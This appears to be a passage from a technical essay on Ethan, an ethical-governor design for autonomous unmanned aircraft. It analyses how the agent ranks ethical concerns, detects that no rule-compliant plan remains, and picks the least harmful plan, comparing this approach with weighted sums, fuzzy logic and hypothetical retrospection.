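An Ethan agent sends the external planner its current goal and the concerns that apply in the current context. The planner checks each new plan against these concerns and annotates it with a list of the concerns it risks violating. In the brake-failure scenario, the annotation for turning left lists damage to the aircraft and a collision with airport hardware, while the one for turning right lists damage to the aircraft and a collision with people. The annotations don't include the concerns' ranks, so the agent looks those up itself.

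Dennis and colleagues wrote a stand-in planner for each scenario, with fixed plans and annotations, rather than building a general planner. The annotations are somewhat imprecise. For instance, the runway has lights on both sides, but only the left turn is annotated as hitting them. The omission doesn't affect the choice here, because hitting a person already makes the right turn worse.

A real planner would need a definite threshold for "risks violating". If it marked every conceivable violation, almost any manoeuvre at a busy airport would violate every concern, and the ranking could not separate the plans. Marking only probable violations might leave a plan with a one-in-twenty chance of killing someone unmarked. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* leaves open how far annotations should include an outcome's severity and the uncertainty about it.

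The agent could instead send the planner its whole ranking and ask for the most ethical plan. Dennis and colleagues considered this but preferred to keep the ranking private, because revealing it can be undesirable. They give no example, but exploitation, which worries Dubot, could be one. Someone who knows which harms an aircraft will accept could manoeuvre it into accepting them. But the privacy is only partial, because the planner still sees the unranked concerns, and anyone who sees both those concerns and the plans the agent carries out could gradually infer the ranking.

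### Overlapping contexts

Flight phases do not overlap, but other contexts can. An aircraft might be taxiing at an airstrip that is also in a nature reserve. Dennis and colleagues describe the resulting problem with two contexts, c₁ and c₂:

- c₁ contains E(c₁, φ₁, 1) and E(c₁, φ₂, 2).
- c₂ contains E(c₂, φ₁, 1) and E(c₂, φ₃, 2).

Suppose φ₁ is damage to the aircraft, φ₂ is hitting the runway lights and φ₃ is hitting a deer. The aircraft's brakes fail, and it can turn left into the lights or right into the deer. Both outcomes are worse than damaging the aircraft, but neither context has a ranking that compares the lights with the deer.

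φ₂ and φ₃ both have rank 2, but nobody has judged them equally bad, so they are incomparable rather than tied. The difference matters when a third outcome is involved. If hitting the lights and hitting the deer were tied, anything worse than hitting the lights would also be worse than hitting the deer, but this does not follow if they are incomparable. Dennis and colleagues say that the combined policies form a preorder, an ordering that can leave some pairs unranked, and that plan selection would have to change to allow for this. Contexts may also contradict each other, if one ranks φ₁ above φ₂ and the other does the reverse.

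One option is to merge the rankings, but copying the numbers unchanged is unsafe. In the published scenarios, hitting people has rank 3 when the brakes fail, and damaging critical infrastructure, such as power lines, has rank 4 when fuel is low. If both contexts applied and the software kept these numbers, it would treat damaging power lines as worse than hitting people.

Merging the comparisons from different scenarios is safer. In the low-fuel scenario, hitting people is worse than damaging infrastructure. In the brake-failure scenario, hitting a crewed aircraft is worse than hitting people. So hitting a crewed aircraft is worse than damaging infrastructure, although neither scenario includes both concerns. Some gaps remain after merging; for example, airport hardware still has no ranking against critical infrastructure.

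Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues returned to the problem in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), using Juno, an ethical agent for smart homes. Their general framework merges the ethical settings of all the contexts that apply, but they leave the merging strategy unspecified. For Juno, they require overlapping contexts to agree on any value that both set. This prevents contradictions but would not fill the gap between the lights and the deer, whose contexts would pass the test because they share only φ₁ and agree on it. Juno's utilitarian reasoning can still compare outcomes from different contexts because its utilities, unlike Ethan's ranks, share a common scale.

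A builder could use weights to put the concerns on a common scale. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) describes an earlier system that gives duties weights and scores each action by the weighted sum of the duties it satisfies. But under a simple sum, enough minor violations can outweigh a grave one, which Ethan's ranking rules out. If harming a person had a weight of 10 and each minor concern a weight of 1, the agent would harm the person to avoid violating eleven minor concerns.

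The formal ranking could also settle some comparisons. Harming animals is formally worse than damaging property, so the agent would hit the lights rather than the animals. The builder would first have to record which formal concern each substantive concern came from, which the prototype does not do. The ranking would not help when both outcomes breach the same formal concern, such as hitting people on the runway and hitting people in a crewed aircraft.

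Another option is to accept a partial order. *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment* (2023) proposes giving language models an ethical policy to reason with, and defines that policy as a partial order. Its policies have three levels of detail. The most abstract might put loyalty above impartiality, the next would put loyalty to a friend above professional impartiality, and the most specific would also fix the details of the case. A governor with a partial order could discard every plan that ranks below another, but it would need some other way to choose among the rest, such as taking the first plan on the list. The guarantee would also be weaker, since the agent could show only that no available plan was known to be more ethical.

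The agent could also ask a human. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* suggests that an ethical reasoner may need to find out what people want before it decides whether to intervene. A home-support robot might check that a smoker understands the risks and then let them smoke. An aircraft rolling towards a deer does not have time to ask. When the designers know all the contexts, it would be better to ask people before the aircraft flies. Software could list every pair of concerns that overlapping contexts leave unranked, and people could then rank each pair.

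### Unknown contexts

Designers cannot prepare such a list for a context they did not foresee. Dennis and colleagues therefore propose context agents, programs that represent particular settings. When an aircraft enters an unfamiliar context, it sends its formal concerns to the context agent, which replies with the substantive concerns that, if violated there, would breach the formal ones. At a hospital landing pad, for example, the agent might translate "do not harm people" into "do not block the ambulance entrance". The aircraft does not send its ranking, so its policy stays private.

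The proposal depends on the aircraft and the context agent using the same definitions of the formal concerns. If the hospital's program counted disturbing patients' sleep as harm but the aircraft's designers meant only physical injury, the aircraft might treat noise as seriously as a collision. The aircraft would also need a way to rank the new concerns. It could give each one the rank of the formal concern behind it, but then all the outcomes that harm people would tie. None of the four formal concerns is about obeying rules, so the aircraft would have to send a fifth to cover local flying rules.

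Ethan relies on an external agent to supply a ranking for each context. Dennis and colleagues left these context agents to future work, and in 2021 Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues noted that nobody had explained how they would supply the rankings.

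## Detecting that no compliant plan is left

The ranking of concerns has no effect until the agent concludes that rule-following has failed. Ethan can reach this conclusion either because the agent has no plan available for its goal or because it has tried a plan that does not appear to be working.

Once the agent believes that its brakes have failed, none of the remaining take-off plans applies. It has no plan available, so it can call the external planner at once. Detecting that a plan isn't working is harder, because the agent has to act and then wait to see what happens.

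### Ethan's reasoning cycle

In Gwendolen, the language that Dennis and colleagues extended to make Ethan, an agent works through the steps of its intentions and regularly checks its sensors and messages for new beliefs. When a step requires a new plan, the agent collects the applicable plans from its library and selects one. Ethan adds a record of past attempts and a call to the planner, so the cycle becomes:

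1. The agent finds the plans whose triggers and guards match its current goal and beliefs.
2. It removes any plan that it has already used once for this goal.
3. If any plans remain, it selects the most ethical one, records the choice and begins to carry it out.
4. If none remain, it sends the planner its goal and the ethical concerns that apply.
5. The planner returns new, annotated plans. The agent adds them to a library for the current goal and selects from them in the same way.

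Removing used plans lets the agent move on. Otherwise, it could select the same right turn for as long as the guard held. The record of a used plan contains the plan's identifier and the values that matched its variables, so the same plan with a different route would apparently count as a new attempt. Each record also belongs to a particular goal, so a right turn that failed against one intruder is available again for the next.

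The drawback is that the agent tries each plan only once. A right turn might fail at first and become the best option ten seconds later, but the agent would not retry it unless the planner happened to generate it again.

### The Erratic Intruder

Dennis and colleagues based their scenarios on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In the Erratic Intruder scenario, an unmanned aircraft is cruising through civil airspace when an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The intruder's pilot may be malicious or badly trained.

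When the detect-and-avoid sensor reports the intruder, the agent adopts the goal of avoiding a collision. Its one ordinary plan for this goal is to request a route that turns right, follow it, and wait briefly for the turn to take effect. The goal counts as achieved when the agent no longer believes an intruder is approaching head-on.

After the wait, the intruder is still approaching. The agent has used its only compliant plan, so it calls the planner, which returns three more:

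| Plan | Concerns it risks violating, with ranks | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Breaking the turn-right rule (2) | The agent tries it first, and it fails |
| Emergency landing | Breaking the 500-foot rule (2), hitting objects on the ground (3), hitting an aircraft (4) | The agent never tries it |
| Return to base | Hitting an aircraft (4) | The agent tries it second, and it succeeds |

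The agent turns left first because that plan's worst violation has the lowest rank. The intruder matches the turn. Both remaining plans risk hitting an aircraft, but the emergency landing risks other violations too, so the agent returns to base. This time the intruder stops approaching.

The order of these attempts depends on a questionable annotation. The planner lists no collision risk for the left turn, although a left turn can put both aircraft on the same side if the other pilot follows the rule and turns right. If the planner had listed this risk, the left turn would have looked worse than returning to base, because it would have carried the same risk and also broken a rule. The agent would then have flown the successful plan first.

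Returning to base also complicates the idea that the agent breaks rules only as a last resort. That plan's annotation includes neither of the two rules of the air on the agent's list, so by that list the plan was compliant. But the agent broke the turn-right rule first, because it ranks a possible collision as worse than breaking a rule.

A defender of the design could reply that returning to base was not compliant. *Rules of the Air* (2024), the International Civil Aviation Organization's standard, forbids flying so close to another aircraft as to create a collision hazard. If the agent's rules included this one, none of the planner's three plans complied. So whether the agent broke a rule too soon depends on which rules its designers gave it.

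### None found and none exists

Three claims about the agent's situation are easy to confuse:

- No untried plan in the agent's library applies.
- The planner returned no compliant plan.
- No compliant plan exists.

Before it calls the planner, Ethan checks only that its library contains no untried plan that applies. This check is reliable because the library is a finite list and the guards test the agent's own beliefs. But it doesn't establish that no compliant manoeuvre is possible in the airspace. In the Erratic Intruder scenario, the library contained one avoidance plan, so a single failed turn was enough to trigger the call to the planner.

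The agent could read the annotations to find out whether the planner had returned a compliant plan. Ethan has no separate step for this, but a plan with no violations would win the comparison anyway. However, an empty annotation would not prove that a plan complied, because the list of concerns includes only two of the rules of the air.

Ethan never establishes that no compliant plan exists, and in the Erratic Intruder scenario one may well have existed. ICAO's head-on rule requires each aircraft to alter its heading to the right but doesn't specify by how much. The planner didn't offer a sharper right turn, which would still have complied, or a right turn combined with a climb, which might have.

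The planner was a stand-in with hard-coded answers, so it could not have offered other plans. The scenario shows how the agent chooses from a list of plans, but provides no evidence that the list was complete. The low-fuel scenario has the same limitation. Its agent calls the planner if it "cannot locate a safe landing site", but a safe site might lie just beyond the area the agent has considered.

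A similar gap can appear when engineers translate the law into logic. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, formalised a British rule that an aircraft's commander must take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision. They used exactly the same formula as for the turn-right rule:

□(B intruder ⇒ ◊B emergency-avoid)

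In words, whenever the agent believes there is an intruder, it will eventually believe that it has entered its emergency-avoidance phase, in which the aircraft follows a route to the right. Webster and colleagues argue that this is sufficient because their agent has no other way to avoid a collision. This is true of their design, but the formula reduces "all possible measures" to the one measure that the program contains. If the agent had a second way to avoid a collision, the formula would no longer capture the rule.

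### What a complete planner would add

A complete planner finds a plan whenever one exists in its model of the world. If it searches for compliant plans and finds none, then none exists in the model. This is much closer to what a builder would like to claim, but it still depends on the model. A planner that considers only turns of 10, 20 or 30 degrees will never find a 25-degree turn. If its model has the wrong speed for the intruder, it may also reject a manoeuvre that would have worked.

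To show that no compliant plan is left, a planner has to account for every possible plan, which can take a lot of searching. Suppose an aircraft can choose from seven headings, three vertical movements and three speeds. This gives 63 possible manoeuvres, which a computer can check quickly. But there are 63⁵, or about 992 million, possible plans made of five manoeuvres in a row. A good planner can rule out many of these together, but it can stop early only if it finds a compliant plan.

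The builder must also decide what counts as a successful plan when the intruder's pilot can react. If a plan has to work against everything the pilot might do, few compliant plans will qualify, and the agent will break the rules sooner. The builder could instead require a plan to work only against the pilot's expected behaviour, but then the planner may keep producing compliant plans that fail when the pilot flies erratically.

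Meanwhile, the two aircraft are getting closer. A practical compromise is to search all of a small, fixed set of manoeuvres, such as the 63 above, or to search a larger set until a deadline. If the search fails, the agent has found no compliant plan in that set or in that time. This is weaker than showing that none exists, but stronger than Ethan's guarantee, because the agent would have searched for a compliant alternative before breaking a rule. A minimum-violation planner could combine the two steps, since it selects a compliant plan whenever its search includes one.

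### How long to wait

Ethan decides whether a manoeuvre has failed by waiting for a set time and then checking whether it still believes the intruder is approaching. The following example is illustrative and its figures do not come from the Ethan study. Two aircraft are 5 km apart and closing at 200 knots, or about 103 metres per second. If turning does not change the closing speed, they will meet in about 49 seconds. With waits of 15 seconds, the agent has time for three attempts:

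| Seconds since detection | Distance left | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 km | Turns right |
| 15 | 3.5 km | Turns left |
| 30 | 1.9 km | Returns to base |
| 45 | 0.4 km | Finishes its third wait |

The agent in the Erratic Intruder scenario needed three attempts. If the planner had taken five seconds to respond, the third wait would have ended too late, after 50 seconds. At a closing speed of 400 knots, the aircraft would meet in about 24 seconds, leaving the agent time for only one full attempt.

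The aircraft also needs time to turn. In a flight simulation of a head-on encounter, Webster and colleagues measured a turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second. At that rate, an aircraft turns about 12 degrees in 15 seconds, and reversing course to return to base takes more than three and a half minutes. If it turned right for 15 seconds and then left for 15 seconds, it would end up back on its original heading. Each manoeuvre starts where the last one ended, so a builder has to test the whole sequence.

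Simplified models can hide this problem. Webster and colleagues first used a model in which the aircraft changed heading instantly. It predicted that the two aircraft would pass 1,129 feet apart, but in the more detailed flight simulation they passed 820 feet apart. When the researchers added the measured turn rate to the simpler model, its prediction fell to 929 feet.

They then used the improved model to check that the aircraft stayed at least 500 feet from the intruder, for sensor ranges from 16,700 feet (about 5 km, as in the example above) to 20,000 feet. One right turn was enough at every range, but their intruder flew straight and did not react. The same manoeuvre could fail at any of these ranges if the intruder's pilot copied every turn.

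The formula for "all possible measures" requires the agent to enter its avoidance phase *eventually* but sets no deadline, so proving it does not show that the agent will respond in time. An agent that took a minute would satisfy the formula, but in the illustrative example the aircraft would have met 11 seconds before that.

### Giving up too early or too late

An agent that gives up too early may abandon a manoeuvre that is working. In the simpler model of Webster and colleagues, the aircraft turned 10.6 degrees to the right, which takes about 13 seconds at the measured rate. An Ethan agent that waited only five seconds would judge the turn less than halfway through. It might then turn left just as the other pilot, following the rule, turned right. This would create the danger the rule exists to prevent, and the agent would already have used up its right turn.

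An unsuitable sensor can cause the same mistake. Webster and colleagues used a proximity sensor that reported any aircraft within 20,000 feet, even if it was not on a collision course. This worked for their agent, which kept manoeuvring to avoid the intruder until it was out of range. If a builder connected Ethan to this sensor and treated each report as a head-on intruder, a successful right turn would look like a failure, because the other aircraft would still be in range after 15 seconds. Ethan needs a sensor that detects whether the danger remains.

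Programming errors can have a similar effect. Webster and colleagues found that their agent sometimes failed to delete an old belief about its fuel level. If Ethan failed to delete an old belief about an intruder, it could break rules to avoid an aircraft that had already gone.

If the agent gives up on finding a compliant plan too late, it has less room for other maneuvers. If it keeps turning right when that clearly isn't working, it follows the head-on rule but neglects the pilot's duty to take whatever action will best avert a collision.

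Ethan's test for success could also delay the fallback. The agent considers the collision avoided when it no longer believes that an intruder is approaching, so if a sensor lost track of the intruder, the agent could return to cruising as if the manoeuvre had succeeded. If the sensor then detected the intruder again, the agent would adopt a new goal with no record of past attempts, and its compliant plan could become available again. If the sensor kept cutting out, the agent might repeat the right turn several times without ever reaching the fallback.

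A builder can choose a better waiting time by working backwards from the collision. If the aircraft will meet in T seconds and the last alternative takes A seconds, the agent must start it within T − A seconds. In the example, an alternative that takes 20 seconds must start within about 29 seconds, which leaves 14 seconds for each of two earlier attempts. At a higher closing speed there might be time for only one earlier attempt, or none, so the agent should not use the same wait in every encounter.

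The lower layers of the software could do this calculation and alert the agent when the predicted gap between the aircraft stopped growing or time was running out. The alert would need separate testing. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, Dennis lists how to get the information needed to start ethical reasoning as an open question.

### Breaking the law or breaking its encoding

The agent's version of the head-on rule is just "turn right". The law also lets a pilot-in-command depart from the rules when this is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". ICAO's rules use these words, and so do the European rules of the air, as Albania's official guidance for pilots shows (Albcontrol, *ENR 1 General rules and procedures*, 2023).

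The American exception, in section 91.3 on eCFR, lets a pilot deviate from the rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot must send a written report if the regulator requests one.

When the agent turns left after a failed right turn, it breaks the encoded rule but not necessarily the law, because the exception missing from the encoded rule may cover the turn.

A departure is hard to call "absolutely necessary" if a sharper right turn would have worked, and Ethan does not establish that no such option existed. An operator could argue that a human pilot cannot search every possible manoeuvre either, and has to act on what seems necessary at the time. UK CAA's *SPO.GEN.107 Pilot-in-command responsibilities and authority*, a British rule for specialised flying, supports this reading. In an emergency that requires an immediate decision, the pilot must take any action that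 he or she "considers necessary under the circumstances". Ethan can come closer to meeting this standard because it depends on the pilot's judgement. ICAO's wording refers to the circumstances themselves, so an operator relying on it would benefit from a record of the compliant plans that the agent considered.

Under the American and British exceptions, the agent should also break no more rules than it needs to and return to normal flight when the danger has passed. Ethan broadly meets these requirements. It avoids unnecessary violations of the rules on its list and returns to its cruise phase once it no longer believes there is an intruder.

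It is less clear who would exercise the permission. ICAO defines the pilot-in-command as the pilot whom the operator or owner puts in charge of the flight. This pilot is responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not", so a remote pilot could remain in command while software flies the aircraft. Webster and colleagues assume that a remote pilot can always take control. But these rules allow the pilot to depart from them and do not mention a program that departs before the pilot has decided. If nobody is in command, it is not obvious who may use the exception.

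Engineers could add the exception to the encoded rule, for example "turn right unless a right turn has already failed". A left turn would then count as compliant. However, the agent would still need the parts of a fallback governor: a way to detect failure, a source of alternatives and a method for choosing among them. For the rules of the air, the governor can therefore be seen as a way to carry out the law's own exception.

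Having no compliant plan left does not excuse every harm that follows. Article 249 of the Air Navigation Order, in *Prohibited behaviour, directives, rules, powers and penalties*, provides that the rules of the air do not excuse anyone who neglects the precautions that ordinary aviation practice requires. An operator whose aircraft had only one plan for avoiding a collision might struggle to argue that the emergency, rather than the design, left it without a lawful option.

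## Selecting the least unethical plan

When every plan from the external planner risks some harm, an Ethan agent uses the plan order, Dennis and colleagues' rule for comparing any two plans, to decide which is the least bad.

### The plan order

Let S₁ be the set of concerns that plan p₁ violates, and S₂ the set that plan p₂ violates. Under the 2013 definition, p₁ is more ethical than p₂ if at least one of these conditions holds:

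1. S₂ contains a concern whose rank i is higher than the rank j of every concern in S₂.
2. For some rank i, S₁ contains fewer concerns of that rank than S₂ does, and for each concern in S₁ with a higher rank k, S₂ contains exactly one concern of rank k.

If neither plan is more ethical than the other, the two are equally ethical.

No pair of plans can meet condition 1 as printed, because it compares S₂ with itself and so requires a concern to outrank itself. The second "S₂" should almost certainly be S₁. The condition then means that p₂ violates a graver concern than any p₁ violates, which fits the researchers' stated aim of favouring plans that violate the fewest concerns, "both in number and in gravity".

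The misprint matters little because condition 2 covers the same cases. If the gravest concern in S₂ outranks every concern in S₁, then S₂ has at least one concern of that rank, S₁ has none, and neither has any of a higher rank.

The words "exactly one" in condition 2 are a bigger problem. Suppose plan A violates two concerns of rank 2, while plan B violates one of rank 2 and one of rank 1. A has fewer rank-1 violations, and for each of A's rank-2 violations there is exactly one in B, so A is more ethical than B. But B has fewer rank-2 violations and none of higher rank, so B is also more ethical than A. Changing "exactly one" to "the same number" removes the contradiction and makes B the more ethical plan. The fault has no effect in the published scenarios, because the only concerns there that share a rank are the two rules of the air in the Erratic Intruder scenario, and nothing ranks below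 them.

With both corrections, the order becomes a simple procedure:

1. Find the gravest concern that each plan violates. If one plan's gravest concern has a lower rank, that plan wins.
2. If the ranks are equal, count each plan's violations at that rank. The plan with fewer wins.
3. If the counts are equal, move down to the next rank and count again.
4. If the counts are equal at every rank, the plans tie and the agent may take either.

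Let nₖ(p) be the number of concerns of rank k that plan p violates. At the highest k where nₖ(p₁) and nₖ(p₂) differ, the plan with the smaller number is more ethical. This rule makes every pair of plans comparable and rules out cycles, so any finite list of plans contains at least one that no other plan is more ethical than. A plan that avoids some of another plan's violations and adds none is always more ethical.

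The procedure can count violations at every rank because all the concerns apply at once. By contrast, a lower-ranked contrary-to-duty obligation applies only after the agent has violated a higher-ranked one.

### Brake Failure and Fuel Low

In the Brake Failure scenario, with the ranks from the text of the 2013 paper, the aircraft's options are:

- **Turn left:** risks damaging the aircraft (1) and hitting the runway lights (2).
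- **Turn right:** risks damaging the aircraft (1) and hitting a member of staff (3).
- **Continue straight on:** risks hitting a crewed aircraft (4).

In the Fuel Low scenario, the planner offers three unsafe landing sites:

- **A field with power lines:** damages critical infrastructure (4), hits objects on the ground (3), breaks the 500-foot rule (2) and damages the aircraft (1).
- **A field with people in it:** hits people (5) and breaks the 500-foot rule (2).
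- **An empty public road:** damages critical infrastructure (4) and breaks the 500-foot rule (2).

| Comparison | Gravest ranks | Next step | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 2 and 3 | None needed | Left |
| Left or straight on | 2 and 4 | None needed | Left |
| Right or straight on | 3 and 4 | None needed | Right |
| Road or people | 4 and 5 | None needed | Road |
| Power lines or people | 4 and 5 | None needed | Power lines |
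| Road or power lines | 4 and 4 | One violation each at rank 4, then none against one at rank 3 | Road |

The agent therefore turns left in the first scenario and lands on the road in the second. The number of violations matters only when plans are equally grave. Continuing straight ranks last even though it violates one concern, fewer than either turn. Landing in the field with power lines ranks above landing in the field with people, although it violates twice as many concerns.

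### Numbers, severity and probability

In the last comparison in the table, landing on the road counts as damaging critical infrastructure, presumably because the road itself is infrastructure. Ethan ignores the degree of damage, so it treats a scraped road surface and a broken power line as the same violation. The agent chooses the road only because landing on the power lines also hits objects on the ground. If the annotation for the power lines had listed just the infrastructure and the 500-foot rule, the two plans would have tied, and the agent could have chosen the power lines and cut off a town's electricity.

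The order also compares plans by which concerns they violate, regardless of how many people are at risk. Suppose the aircraft without brakes can turn sharply right, towards one worker and a runway light, or gently right, towards a group of 20 people. Both turns would damage the aircraft. The sharp turn violates concerns of ranks 1, 2 and 3, while the gentle turn violates only those of ranks 1 and 3, so the agent would turn towards the 20 people to avoid hitting the light.

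A designer can change the counts by dividing the concerns differently. If the list had separate entries for hitting staff and hitting passengers, both at rank 3, a plan that endangered one staff member and one passenger would count as two violations, while a plan that endangered 20 passengers would count as one.

The agent also ignores probability, so it treats a remote risk the same as a certainty. For example, suppose the aircraft in the Fuel Low scenario can land in one of two fields. Landing in the first carries a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person. Landing in the second is certain to destroy a power line but cannot hurt anyone directly. The first landing violates a concern of rank 5 and the second a concern of rank 4, so the agent chooses the second. Over a million such choices, it would destroy a million power lines to avoid hitting about one person.

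Almost every flight over a town carries some chance of killing somebody, and society accepts that risk, so it is hard to defend this approach as the proper respect for human life. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) observe that the earlier work on Ethan does not address how likely each outcome is. They draw on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that forbidding an action whenever it has any chance of breaking a rule is too restrictive.

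A probability threshold in the planner's annotations would exclude remote risks, but a fixed threshold would also exclude a risk just below it, even when the action had little benefit. Letting the threshold rise with the action's benefits could address this, but Kolker and colleagues warn that it could also turn the rule into an elaborate form of utilitarianism, which people who believe in strict rules want to avoid.

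### Adding up the harms

A weighted sum handles all three problems. The builder gives each kind of harm a weight. Each harm in a plan is scored by multiplying its weight by its probability and by the number of victims or the severity, and the plan's total is the sum of these scores. The agent takes the plan with the lowest total. In the example of the two fields, it would accept the one-in-a-million risk unless the weight for a person were more than a million times the weight for a power line.

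The difficulty is that someone has to decide how many power lines a person is worth. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of scoring an injury at −10 and a death at −100. Ten injuries then equal one death, which does not match most people's intuition.

Poorly chosen weights can also undo the priorities that the ranking was meant to express. The simplest method is to use the ranks themselves as weights and add them up. The table compares this with weights that double at each rank (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16).

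| Plan | Ranks violated | Sum of ranks | Sum of doubling weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 1, 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Turn right | 1, 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Straight on | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Empty road | 2, 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Power lines | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 | 15 |
| People | 2, 5 | 7 | 18 |

Both methods select the left turn and the road, as Ethan does. But when the agent adds up the ranks, it treats hitting a member of staff and hitting a crewed aircraft as equally bad. It also prefers landing among people to landing among power lines, so it would land among the people if the road were blocked.

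The doubling weights reproduce Ethan's order exactly, because each weight is greater than the sum of all the lower ones, provided no plan violates two concerns of the same rank. If a plan can violate up to m concerns at each rank, each weight must be m + 1 times the one below it. Adding the weights therefore preserves the priorities, but multiplying them by probabilities does not, because a small enough chance of hitting a person then counts for less than certain damage to a power line. The builder wanted this result in the two fields, but it means the agent no longer puts people first in every case.

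Earlier BDI programs used both approaches. Dennis and colleagues cite work by Visser and others in which an agent counts the unranked desires each plan satisfies, and work by Sardiña and Shapiro in which an agent ranks its goals and selects plans much as Ethan does.

The ranking has two practical advantages over a weighted sum. People can read "hitting people is worse than damaging infrastructure" and say whether they agree, but they have to calculate the effect of a set of weights. The ranking is also easier to verify. With five concerns that a plan either violates or doesn't, there are 32 possible annotations for one plan and 32,768 combinations for three plans, and a computer can check them all. Probabilities vary continuously, so an engineer would have to divide them into ranges or prove the result mathematically.

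Dennis and Fisher describe encountering this problem with a robot from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. Alan Winfield and colleagues had built the robot a consequence engine, a program that simulates each possible action before the robot moves. It scored each action with a weighted sum of how close people and the robot would each come to danger and how close the robot would get to its goal, then chose the action with the best score. To verify the system, the researchers replaced the sum with logical rules that compared how severe each outcome was and whether a human or the robot would suffer it. The article also warns that multi-objective optimisation, which searches for good trade-offs between several aims, makes a system harder to understand and verify.

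### Grading the risk

In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) replace the yes-or-no violation with a level of risk. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. An illness severity of 7 out of 10 might count as "high" to degree 0.6 and "medium" to degree 0.4.

In their case study, a patient refuses medicine from a care robot. The robot scores the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition from 0 to 10, and a set of rules converts the scores into a low, medium or high risk of physical harm. If the risk is low, the robot accepts the refusal. If it is medium, the robot tries again later, and if it is high, the robot tries again at once.

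Dyoub and Lisi verify the rules by translating them into a fuzzy Petri net, a diagram that tracks how the truth of one statement affects the next. They search it for missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules, and found none in the case study. When they compared the model with a reference model meant to represent expert judgement, they found that the original rules had left out the long-term consequences of refusing the medicine. After they added these, one of two test cases still failed because the model's degree of support for "try again later" was 0.64 and the reference required more than 0.7.

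Such a model can distinguish a scraped road from a blackout. It has not yet been tested on the kind of choice a fallback governor makes, because the case study considers only one type of harm to one person. The robot never has to weigh a high risk to property against a low risk to life. The checks on the rules also do not show that the robot picks the least bad of several plans. Dyoub and Lisi had implemented only the risk-assessment module when they published the work.

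### Hypothetical retrospection

Kolker and colleagues incorporate probability differently in their 2023 paper. They adapt Hansson's method of hypothetical retrospection, which judges a choice by whether the agent could defend it afterwards, given what it knew at the time. Suppose someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If they toss the coin and lose, they can still defend the choice, because they had an even chance of something much better. Someone who takes the apple has no good defence for passing up that chance.

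In the computer version, each possible outcome supplies an argument for the action that led to it. An outcome of one action defeats an outcome of another if two things are true:

- The other outcome broke a moral principle that this one did not.
- The other action was more likely to break that principle in the first place.

The agent adds up the probabilities of each action's undefeated outcomes and takes the action with the highest total.

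In the example of the two fields, suppose the principles are "do not hit people" and "do not damage infrastructure", with equal standing. The risky landing has a defensible outcome with probability 0.999999, since only the fatal outcome could be defeated. The other landing always destroys the power line. The likely outcome of the risky landing defeats that outcome, so the other landing's probability of a defensible outcome is 0. The agent therefore chooses the risky landing, despite its one-in-a-million chance of killing someone.

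The 2025 paper extends the method from single actions to sequences of actions and lets people rank the moral theories. An objection based on a lower-ranked theory no longer counts if a higher-ranked theory favours the plan it opposes. If "do not hit people" ranks first in the example, the objection to destroying the power line no longer counts, because that plan is very slightly safer for people. The agent then destroys the power line, just as Ethan would. Kolker and colleagues had admitted a similar problem in 2023, when they sorted harms and benefits into classes and found that a harm or benefit in a higher class takes priority however unlikely it is.

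No method can fully satisfy both demands, because if people have strict priority, no risk to a person is small enough to ignore. A builder has to compromise on one of them, and Ethan's order keeps the strict priority but does not account for how likely the harm is.

Kolker and colleagues tested the 2025 planner on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. New supplies arrive in 200 minutes. For every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying and Carla has a 10% chance. When Hal's and Carla's interests ranked equally, the planner chose to take the insulin, even after the researchers added an equally ranked rule against stealing. When Carla's interests came first, it chose not to take it. The planner solved each of seven versions of this small problem in under 80 milliseconds on a laptop.

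A method in which each plan's score depends on objections from all the other plans is harder to verify than Ethan's order, because adding a third plan can change which of the first two is better. Ethan compares two plans using only their own annotations, so an engineer can check the comparison one pair at a time.

A builder could keep Ethan's order and partly account for probability by splitting each concern into bands. For example, "likely to hit a person" could stay at the top of the ranking, while "remote chance of hitting a person" could go below "certain to destroy a power line". Each band would be ranked as a separate concern, so the number of possible annotations would remain finite. Bands could also distinguish hitting one person from hitting many.

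Probability bands give people more to rank, since five outcomes in four bands make 20 concerns. A tiny change in probability can also move a plan from one band to the next. The bands have to suit the task. The 2023 implementation accepts verbal estimates on a scale that Kent devised for intelligence reports. The lowest band on that scale, "almost certainly not", covers probabilities of about 2% to 12%, so a 1% chance of killing someone would fall below it.

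### Ethical principles for whole plans

An annotation lists the harms that a plan may cause but not how they come about, which many people think also matters. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel define what several well-known ethical principles require of a whole plan. They argue that judging actions one at a time can give the wrong answer. For example, a strictly utilitarian agent that judged each action separately could never accept a small loss now as a necessary step towards a much greater benefit later.

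| Principle | When a plan is permissible | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | None of its actions is bad in itself | Polynomial |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable outcome has a higher total utility | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Leaving out some of its actions would not prevent any of the final harms | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian principle | No other plan would prevent any of the final harms | PSPACE-complete |
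| Do no instrumental harm | No harm is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | Its actions are not bad in themselves, it aims at something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means, and the good outweighs the bad | co-NP-complete |

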